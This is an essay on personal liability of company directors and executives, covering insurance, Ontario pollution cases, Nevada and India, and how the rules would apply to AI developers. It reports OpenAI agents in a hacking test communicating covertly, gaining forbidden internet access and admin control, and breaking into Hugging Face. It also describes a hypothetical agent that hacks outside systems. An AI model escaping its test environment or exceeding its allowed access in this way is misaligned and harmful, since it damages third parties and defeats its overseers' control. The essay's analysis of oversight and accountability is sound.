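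The most likely explanation is that investors want money, and most of what is available would come from the insurer. If investors went to trial and proved deliberate fraud, the insurer could refuse to pay, so both sides have reason to settle first. A regulator that wants to punish someone does not need the insurer's money, so it lacks this reason to settle.

According to Cheffins and Black's *Outside Director Liability Across Countries*, the risk to outside directors is also very low in other countries. Executives sometimes pay large sums. In 2021 Volkswagen announced a $351 million settlement of its claims over the diesel-emissions scandal, towards which four former executives paid up to $10 million each (PropertyCasualty360's *Recent D&O Claims Developments*, 2022). Together, the four paid at most $40 million of the $351 million.

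In Britain, a court may order a director to pay far more than a liquidator could collect from him. Dominic Chandler's net assets would have covered only about 7% of what he was ordered to contribute for wrongful trading at BHS. Court awards are therefore a poor measure of what creditors receive. They also leave out settlements such as Keith Smith's.

### What insurers can do about it

Insurance weakens the incentive to take care, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counteract it by charging riskier customers more, inspecting them, insisting on safety measures or refusing cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. He works for an insurance business, but he acknowledges cases in which insurers charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged them to comply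 superficially and hide information.

He expects insurers to help most where an accident would be catastrophic and would hurt people other than the company's customers. Customers can stop buying a product that injures them, but a factory's neighbours don't have that influence.

Insurers commonly limit moral hazard with a deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder must bear. According to Bucourt, the company pays the deductible on directors' insurance in Canada. This may make the company more careful, but the director who ignored a warning bears none of the loss directly. A deductible that the director had to pay personally would preserve more of the incentive to be careful and still protect him or her from ruin.

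### Toxic releases in Ontario

Northstar Aerospace ran an aircraft factory in Cambridge, Ontario, from 1981 to 2010 and contaminated neighbouring properties with cancer-causing chemicals. It sought bankruptcy protection in 2012, before it had finished cleaning up. That November the province's environment ministry ordered its directors and executives to pay for the work, at an estimated cost of C$16.4 million. They appealed and lost, and in October 2013 they settled for C$4.75 million. The company could not indemnify them. In Ontario's main earlier case, in 1992, directors had paid only C$12,000.

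Under Ontario law, the people who manage or control a polluting site can be liable even if they were not at fault, and the ministry can demand the full clean-up cost from whichever of them is richest. After the settlement, about 70% of the ministry's published clean-up orders named a director or executive, compared with 25% to 50% before.

Bucourt compared 1,239 factories and other sites in Ontario with 519 in neighbouring Quebec. Quebec has similar industries and environmental laws, but its courts follow a different legal tradition and were unlikely to copy Ontario's. Releases followed similar trends in the two provinces before the settlement, then fell in Ontario relative to Quebec over the next three years.

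Bucourt reports a fall of 23%, but the coefficient of −0.21 corresponds to about 19%. The difference seems to come from an error in converting the result from a logarithmic scale. A stricter comparison, which tracks each chemical at each site, gives a fall of about 10% and is statistically weaker. Among companies with sites in both provinces, the fall was about 25%, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects a different mix of companies in Ontario.

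Large companies released less pollution per hour of operation, which suggests that they bought cleaner equipment or supervised their sites better. Small companies instead cut their operating hours by about 4%. This is some evidence that liability discourages useful activity as well as carelessness, although the result is only marginally significant.

The reduction was greatest at companies with a high proportion of wealthy directors. This supports Bucourt's explanation, because these directors had the most to lose. The evidence is not conclusive, because wealthy directors may also sit on the boards of richer companies that can more easily afford cleaner equipment.

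The companies reported the releases themselves, so a board afraid of liability might have wanted lower figures as well as less pollution. The authorities inspect and audit the reports, which limits underreporting but does not remove it.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2018) examines a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies better protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. The subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they spent less on reducing pollution. The decision protected companies rather than individuals, but the rise in emissions shows that people respond when the law shields whoever controls a business.

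The Ontario result is harder to apply to laws that punish executives for carrying on after a warning. Directors in Ontario could reduce their personal risk by cutting pollution, buying insurance or resigning. If a law applies only to directors who knew of a danger, they can also reduce their risk by avoiding information about it.

### Nevada makes its directors safer

In 2001 Nevada changed its law so that, by default, directors and officers were liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. According to *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021), the change applied to every company incorporated there and needed no shareholder vote. Researchers could therefore study companies that had not asked for the protection.

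Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, found that Nevada companies lost value and performed worse after the state removed liability for carelessness but kept it for fraud. The companies also had to correct errors in their published accounts more often. This increase in careless mistakes suggests that the threat of liability had made managers more careful, even though they rarely had to pay.

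Michal Barzuza and David Smith found that Nevada companies corrected their accounts at a rate 40% above the national average, according to the University of Virginia (2011). This is weak evidence on its own, because careless managers may choose to incorporate in Nevada. Donelson and Yust deal with that problem better by comparing companies before and after the change.

More liability can reduce a company's value too. *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) summarises a study which found that companies lost value after a Delaware Supreme Court ruling increased directors' risk of being sued. The study suggests that there is a best level of liability and that moving above or below it does harm. That is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence if Nevada and Delaware had both been close to that level beforehand.

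A company's value is also the wrong measure for laws that protect outsiders. In the five days after the Northstar settlement, shares in Ontario manufacturers fell by 2.6% relative to other Ontario companies' shares, although the result is weak and other news could have contributed. If shareholders lost money because companies had to stop exposing their neighbours to pollution, the law was working as intended.

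Boards may also respond to liability by changing the chief executive's pay. *Effects of Litigation Risk on Board Oversight and CEO Incentive Pay*, a theoretical paper, points out that directors who fear being sued over false accounts can watch the chief executive more closely, or can cut the performance pay that tempts him or her to falsify them. Donelson and Yust found that chief executives' pay in Nevada became less closely tied to performance once boards were safer from liability, whereas the paper's reasoning suggests that boards might have increased performance pay.

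### Directors who leave

Data support the fear that personal liability will make good people refuse to serve. After India introduced personal liability for corporate wrongdoing, fewer people were willing to be independent directors, according to *Does personal liability deter individuals from serving as independent directors?* (Naaraayanan and Nielsen, 2021). Expert directors were more likely to leave, which reduced their companies' value by 1.16%. *Deterrence for Independent Directors and Corporate Boards* (Chakrabarti and Subramanian, 2012) found that independent directors left Indian boards in large numbers after a scandal made personal liability seem more likely.

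In Ontario, Bucourt found no clear increase in departures among independent directors. But wealthy directors left more often, and boards lost between a fifth and a third of their environmental experts, relative to companies with no sites in the province. This loss matters because these experts are the directors most likely to recognise a dangerous leak. Pollution still fell, so the departures did not cancel out the benefit over three years.

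The deterrent effect in India was stronger where directors had weak financial incentives, which suggests that companies could offset some of the effect by paying directors more. The effect may also be much weaker for chief executives, because they would lose a career and often very valuable shares by resigning, while an outside director would lose a part-time fee.

### Not asking and not writing things down

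A law that punishes executives only if they actually knew of a risk gives them a reason not to investigate. Suppose the head of a company that makes medical pumps hears a rumour that one model sometimes stops. A test would cost $50,000. If she orders it and it confirms the fault, she must stop selling the pump or risk punishment. If she doesn't order it, nobody can prove that she knew. She and her engineers may also learn to phone each other instead of writing, because written messages can be used as evidence. Charley Loh's emails about burning dehumidifiers helped to convict him.

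The usual way to deal with executives who avoid learning about a risk is constructive knowledge, under which a court asks what a diligent executive would have discovered. Skipping a test that would have revealed the risk then offers no protection. For example, Miranda Smith's ignorance of her furniture company's affairs did not protect her.

Holding directors liable for what they would have found by checking works better for insolvency than for technical dangers. A judge can work out from old bank statements what a director would have seen. If nobody tested a pump, there may be no way to establish years later what a test would have shown, especially if the company has since changed the design.

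Legislators can discourage companies from avoiding tests that might reveal a danger by requiring the tests and proper records of them, so that skipping one is a breach whatever it would have found. New Zealand's due diligence duty works partly this way, because officers must make sure that the company has a process for learning about hazards. Duties to report to a regulator also help, particularly when they start with something the company cannot easily avoid receiving, such as customer complaints. They help less if they start only when the company's own investigation confirms a danger, because the company can delay the investigation.

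Executives can also try to shift the blame to a subordinate by having them sign the safety certificate. British banks' written statements of responsibilities make this harder, as does the rule applied to Tony Gibson that officers must check the work they delegate.

Deliberate ignorance is much harder to study than resignations or pollution because unasked questions leave no record. The argument that it occurs rests mainly on incentives and individual cases. Strict liability like Ontario's largely removes the incentive to stay ignorant, because directors may have to pay even if they didn't know about a leak, whereas learning of it early may let them stop it. But it also punishes directors who asked every sensible question and were given wrong answers.

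## How the rules would apply to the executives of an AI developer

Executives at the leading AI developers would find it hard to claim they had never asked about the dangers of their products. Their companies test models for dangerous abilities, write up the results and publish some of them. But most of what the companies publish describes general risks, whereas a court would have to decide what a particular executive knew about a particular system, and when.

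### What developers put in writing

Anthropic describes its original safety policy, from September 2023, as a set of "if-then" commitments to apply stronger safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. This threshold resembles a knowledge date whose conditions the company sets in advance. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), also covers risk reports, outside review and governance.

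In its first risk report under version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, Anthropic assessed how far its systems posed catastrophic risks "in light of what we know" about their capabilities and safeguards. A summary on the investment platform Webull describes two training errors disclosed in the August report. In one, a model learned some undesirable behaviour from data meant to teach it to flag that behaviour. Anthropic said it had fixed this during training, and concluded that the benefits of deploying its models still outweighed the risks it had identified. In a lawsuit, the plaintiffs could use such a report to show that the company knew of the errors, and the defendants could use it to show that somebody had weighed them. The business judgment rule would protect directors only if they had done the weighing themselves or had properly relied on whoever did.

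Outside assessments can tie knowledge to a named officer. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, as the company's responsible scaling officer. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions "match my own", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot. A court can order a company to produce the unredacted original.

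In October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic filed a prospectus with the American markets regulator. The chief executive, the finance chief and a majority of the directors must sign such a filing, so they could hardly deny knowing its contents. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that new capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes another warning, that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". The prospectus cites recent cyber-security incidents as an example of what can go wrong, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

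Companies include such warnings partly so that investors cannot later complain that they weren't told. The owner of a hacked computer could use the same warnings as evidence that the directors knew AI agents can do harm on their own, but not that the directors knew one of Anthropic's agents was doing so.

In a more specific, amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic said it expected that it might imminently meet its safety policy's threshold for dramatically faster progress caused by AI, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). It based this on its own estimates and its expectations for future models, not current ones. It also warned that it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

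The filing gives a date only for the executives' knowledge of a forecast about the pace of research, and no executive could be liable for hacking damage on that basis alone. The filing matters more for constructive knowledge. If a company has told investors that its progress may soon speed up sharply, a reasonably diligent officer would expect new dangers to appear sooner and would check for them more often.

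### Who at OpenAI knew about the agents

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes in unusual detail how warnings moved through the company before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which required them to find and exploit software flaws. They left messages for one another on a server that supplied software packages, and got onto the internet through it. The dates below come from the report.

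| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
| 5–6 July | After the package server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, and blocked the routes they knew about |
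| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems and connected it with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its part in the break-in |

An officer can be held liable based on what he or she knew or should have known, but not based on the combined knowledge of the staff. OpenAI had most of the warning signs by 27 June, but they were spread between teams. According to the technical report, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the importance of the agents' messages even on 5 and 6 July. Neither that report nor the company's shorter account names an executive who understood it.

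The case for constructive knowledge is strongest from 5 July. By then OpenAI's agents had taken over part of its research network, and those who responded on 27 June had identified the message board. A diligent head of security would probably have asked what else the agents were doing before letting the tests resume. It is harder to say the same of Sam Altman or a director, because nothing published so far indicates that anyone told them about the outage.

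OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on this point. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". A claimant would quote the second, since constructive knowledge concerns what someone should have noticed. OpenAI's lawyers would answer that courts are supposed to judge without hindsight.

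After 21 July, OpenAI's leaders could not plausibly claim to be surprised by a second break-in, because the company announced that day that it would review the incident with its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group. They would also have a better defence than Boeing's directors had, because OpenAI paused some of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold and moved staff to safety work, at what it describes as significant cost.

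### An invented example: $90 million of damage after the board knew

Fernhill, a hypothetical AI developer, is a solvent Delaware company based in California. Other businesses use its agent to handle orders and correspondence. On 1 March, tests show that the agent sometimes breaks into outside systems to finish a task, and the chief executive reads the results that day. She tells the board on 10 March, and Fernhill withdraws the agent on 1 June. The break-ins cost outsiders $130 million in total, $40 million by 10 March and $90 million after the board knew.

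The table applies each country's law as if Fernhill were subject to it.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Knowledge date | What would excuse the person? | Who could recover the $90 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British wrongful trading | No, because Fernhill is solvent | The day the person should have seen that insolvent liquidation or administration was inevitable | Every step to minimise creditors' losses | Nobody |
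| New Zealand and Australian rules on risky or insolvent trading | No, for the same reason | The day the person should have seen the risk to creditors or suspected insolvency | Reasonable care in New Zealand; in Australia, one of the listed defences or the safe harbour | Nobody |
| Delaware duty of oversight | Yes | 1 March for the chief executive, 10 March for the directors | A genuine response, even if it failed | Fernhill, if it has compensated the victims |
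| Negligence claim by a victim in California | Possibly | The same | A reasonable response, or reasonable reliance on experts | The victims |
| *Park* rule | No, unless the agent is a medical device | None needed | Having no power to prevent the violation | Nobody |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | Probably not, because the agent is an online service | 1 March for the chief executive | An immediate report to the regulator | Nobody, though a court might order compensation in a criminal case |
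| British rules for senior managers | No, unless a bank uses the agent, and then only for the bank's executives | The day the bank's executive knew or should have known | Reasonable steps, which the regulator must show were missing | Nobody |
| New Zealand's workplace-safety duty | Only if the break-ins endanger people | None needed | Due diligence | Nobody |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, if Congress passes it | To Fernhill, but perhaps not to its executives | 1 March at the latest | Reasonable safeguards | Possibly the victims, from Fernhill |

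Only two of the existing rules offer a realistic way to recover the $90 million from individuals. Under the Delaware duty, the result would depend on what the board did between March and June. If the directors never discussed the agent again, the claim would resemble the one against Boeing's directors. The claim would probably fail if the directors ordered a repair in March, received an incorrect report from the engineers in April that it had worked, and withdrew the agent when they learned the truth.

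Suppose instead that the directors kept the agent running because they calculated that it earned more than the break-ins would cost in compensation. The business judgment rule does not protect directors who knowingly let the company break the law, even when their decision is informed, as it was here. Fernhill could argue that nobody had told the agent to hack anyone, but that argument is weaker after 10 March, when the board knew the agent would keep doing it.

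The chief executive knew nine days before the directors did, so she could also be liable for whatever part of the first $40 million arose in those nine days. But a court would allow some time to respond. If the later $90 million of damage accumulated evenly over the 83 days from 10 March to 1 June, it came to about $1.1 million a day. A careful board that took a week to confirm the results and withdraw the agent would therefore have prevented about $82 million of it.

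Victims who sue the directors or the chief executive would keep any damages they win, as the claimants in *Stacey v Altman* hope to. But each victim would have to show that Fernhill caused the break-in and, to hold a director liable, that it happened after the director learned of the risk. *Frances T.* also concerned a physical injury, and Californian courts are less willing to allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. The victims would do better to sue Fernhill, which can pay the damages.

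### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a commercial one. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The owner of a computer that an AI agent had broken into would be materially affected.

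That owner still could not sue the directors for striking the wrong balance. The Delaware Code gives this right only to shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A director meets the duty to balance by making an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could have approved. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith, so an exculpation clause can cover the mistake.

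The structure therefore does more to protect cautious directors than to punish careless ones. If withdrawing Fernhill's agent on 10 March would have cost the company $500 million in sales, an ordinary board might have worried about giving up that much to spare strangers $90 million of damage. It could have justified the withdrawal by citing the risk of lawsuits and lost trust. The board of a public benefit corporation could also have cited the strangers' interests.

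Anthropic's shares were due to start trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to tv3.lt's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą*. The company therefore has many more shareholders who might bring an oversight claim, but they may find it hard to do so without the board's consent. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors. This should help make the board independent of the chief executive and help it argue that it can decide impartially whether to sue them. The same argument ended the claim against the head of human resources at McDonald's.

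### Outside lawsuits as warnings to directors

Petrin argues that lawsuits by outsiders will shape what directors owe the company. A company that may have to pay for the harm its AI does needs directors who try to prevent that harm, and each case it loses warns them that another could follow. After an American jury found that Meta and YouTube had deliberately designed addictive platforms, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what their boards would do about the finding. Under the duty of oversight, the boards cannot simply ignore it, though Petrin notes that no court has yet tested the duty in a case about AI.

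By the same reasoning, an accident at one developer can put the boards of others on notice. Since July 2026, the directors of any company that trains agents capable of hacking have had reason to ask whether their own agents could escape from a test. A board that asked and received a careful answer would have met its duty even if the answer proved wrong.

Petrin also points out that the harms of AI are often hard to foresee, which makes it harder to show that a manager breached a duty. OpenAI's agents used several previously unknown software flaws, which no director could have listed in advance. But the agents' tendency to get round restrictions was visible by late May, and an officer could have known from this that they needed watching without foreseeing the particular flaws.

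Petrin observes that the laws protecting directors who rely on experts do not extend to AI tools. The judge in the Star Entertainment case remarked that using AI summaries instead of carefully reading board papers "would warrant caution". A director of an AI developer who read only a chatbot's summary of a risk report could therefore be in a worse legal position than one who relied on the safety team's summary.

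In the longer run, Petrin expects managers' personal fault to matter less and the quality of the systems they set up to matter more. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports him, because several teams each knew part of what was happening. Some American courts have combined what different employees knew and attributed it all to the company, which would suit this case, but no such method exists for an individual officer. People still made important decisions, though, when somebody advised on 27 June that the test could continue and somebody allowed testing to resume on 7 July. Tony Gibson's conviction also shows that a law can judge an executive by the company's systems and still hold that person responsible.

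### The analogy with wrongful trading

None of the insolvency rules applies to Fernhill, but a legislature could write a similar rule for dangerous AI. The main argument for doing so is that an AI company's owners can also profit from a risk but would never bear all the harm it could cause.

Suppose a developer worth $400 billion learns that one of its agents has a 1-in-200 chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster in the next three months. Leaving the agent running would earn the company $3 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the company ought to withdraw the agent. But the shareholders can lose at most $400 billion, so their expected loss is only $2 billion, and they come out $1 billion ahead on average if the company carries on. Outsiders would bear the other $1.6 trillion of the disaster without compensation, an expected loss of $8 billion. Although the company is solvent, its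 owners have the same kind of incentive as the shareholders of a failing builder.

The $90 million gives Fernhill's owners no such incentive, because the company would have to pay it. The leading developers could pay far more. At the end of September 2026 Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). That would cover all of Fernhill's $130 million about a thousand times. The argument from wrongful trading therefore applies only to harm large enough to ruin the company.

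Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. These commitments do not make Anthropic insolvent, because it receives computing power in return. But if harm on that scale destroyed the business, suppliers claiming for broken contracts would compete with the victims for what was left, and the executives' own money would add very little to it.

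Section 214 could not simply be copied, partly because it protects creditors, and most victims of a future disaster are not creditors yet. On 10 March, the people Fernhill would harm in April had no claims against it, unlike those it had already harmed. English law gives directors of a solvent company little reason to think of such people as creditors. In *Sequana*, even a real risk of future insolvency was not enough to require directors to consider creditors' interests.

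The low probability of disaster is a greater obstacle. A liquidator has to show that the company had no reasonable prospect of avoiding failure, but a 1-in-200 disaster will most likely never happen. Even New Zealand's test of "substantial risk of serious loss" would be hard to apply, because the loss would be enormous but unlikely. A rule for AI would have to be based on both the likelihood and the size of the loss. If it took effect only after a disaster, 199 in 200 boards that took this risk would never be taken to court, and the other would face claims too large for anyone to pay. Penalising officers for ignoring the warning, whether or not harm followed, would avoid this problem. New Zealand's workplace-safety law already works this way.

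Insolvency is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. Accountants on both sides of the BHS case agreed on the increase in net deficiency, but no equivalent figure exists for AI models. Developers' own thresholds come closest. If executives became personally liable when a model crossed a threshold, they would have good reason to set it higher or to delay announcing that the model had crossed it. A regulator or an independent body would therefore have to set the thresholds and commission the tests.

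The last difficulty is that a developer cannot stop others from running a model once they have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company that stops trading takes on no new trading debts, and Fernhill could stop its agent on 1 June because the agent ran on Fernhill's own computers. If Fernhill had published the weights in February, withdrawing the agent would not have stopped the copies other people had downloaded. For released models, a duty that begins when executives learn of the danger may begin too late, so the important decision is how much testing to do before release.

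### What "every step" could mean

OpenAI's changes after the break-in suggest that an every-step defence for an AI agent might include putting more than one barrier between the agent and the internet, monitoring its written reasoning, sending serious alarms to people with authority to stop it, and stopping it if nobody can explain the alarm. For the most severe alarms, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the advice of 27 June would have needed much stronger reasons.

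OpenAI already had some of the safeguards it needed. It was monitoring the reasoning of many other models, but not of those taking this test. It estimates that its current monitoring system, which is better than the one it had in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had switched off certain protections to find out what the models could do. That explains why it removed restrictions on hacking, but it is a weaker reason for not watching the agents, since a monitor that only raises an alarm need not change the result of a test. A court might compare the missing monitor to the missing cones on the wharf in Auckland.

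To take "every step", a director would have to consider everyone at risk. Fernhill's board might warn its paying customers on 11 March and give them a setting that stops the break-ins, while leaving the setting off for everyone else. But the people whose systems the agent enters are mostly strangers to the company. In wrongful trading, directors cannot rely on having protected some creditors at the expense of others, and a defence by Fernhill's directors would fail on the same principle.

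Taken literally, a standard that requires "every" step would be impossible to meet, because there is always one more test to run. As in British law, the word "ought" would have to limit the requirement to the steps a careful developer would have taken at the time. With so little established practice, judges would rely heavily on expert witnesses, many of whom would have worked for a developer or a critic of one.

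### What a safe harbour would require

A strict rule of this kind could make executives withdraw useful systems at the first bad result. Australia's safe harbour, which compares the directors' rescue plan with immediate closure, offers a model for avoiding this. For an AI agent, the obvious equivalent is to compare the executives' plan with immediate withdrawal, and the plan should leave the outsiders at risk better off than withdrawal would.

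Under that test, Fernhill could rarely justify leaving the agent unchanged. Withdrawing it would end the break-ins, whereas an insolvent company's creditors usually lose money whether or not the company closes. A plan would meet the test mainly if withdrawing the agent suddenly would itself be dangerous. For example, if hospitals used the agent to order medicines, Fernhill might reasonably block its access to all other outside systems and keep it running for two weeks while the hospitals arranged a replacement.

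The Australian conditions would need several changes:

- The developer should notify a regulator when it starts to rely on the safe harbour. Australian directors need not tell anyone, but a supplier can at least refuse credit to a company that looks weak, while the owner of a computer cannot refuse to deal with an agent that breaks into it.
- The developer should warn the people it knows to be affected, and keep up with any reports of incidents that the law requires. This would replace the Australian condition about taxes and wages.
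- An outside evaluator with access to the unpublished results should check the plan. The evaluator should be free to tell the regulator that it is not working.
- Protection should end on a fixed date unless new tests support an extension, and immediately if the break-ins continue at a rate the plan did not allow for.

Fernhill's board could have met these conditions in March with a short plan to restrict the agent and test it again, but not by waiting until June. The safe harbour would also have to leave the company's liability unchanged, so that an honest board would escape punishment but the people whose systems the agent had damaged would still receive compensation.
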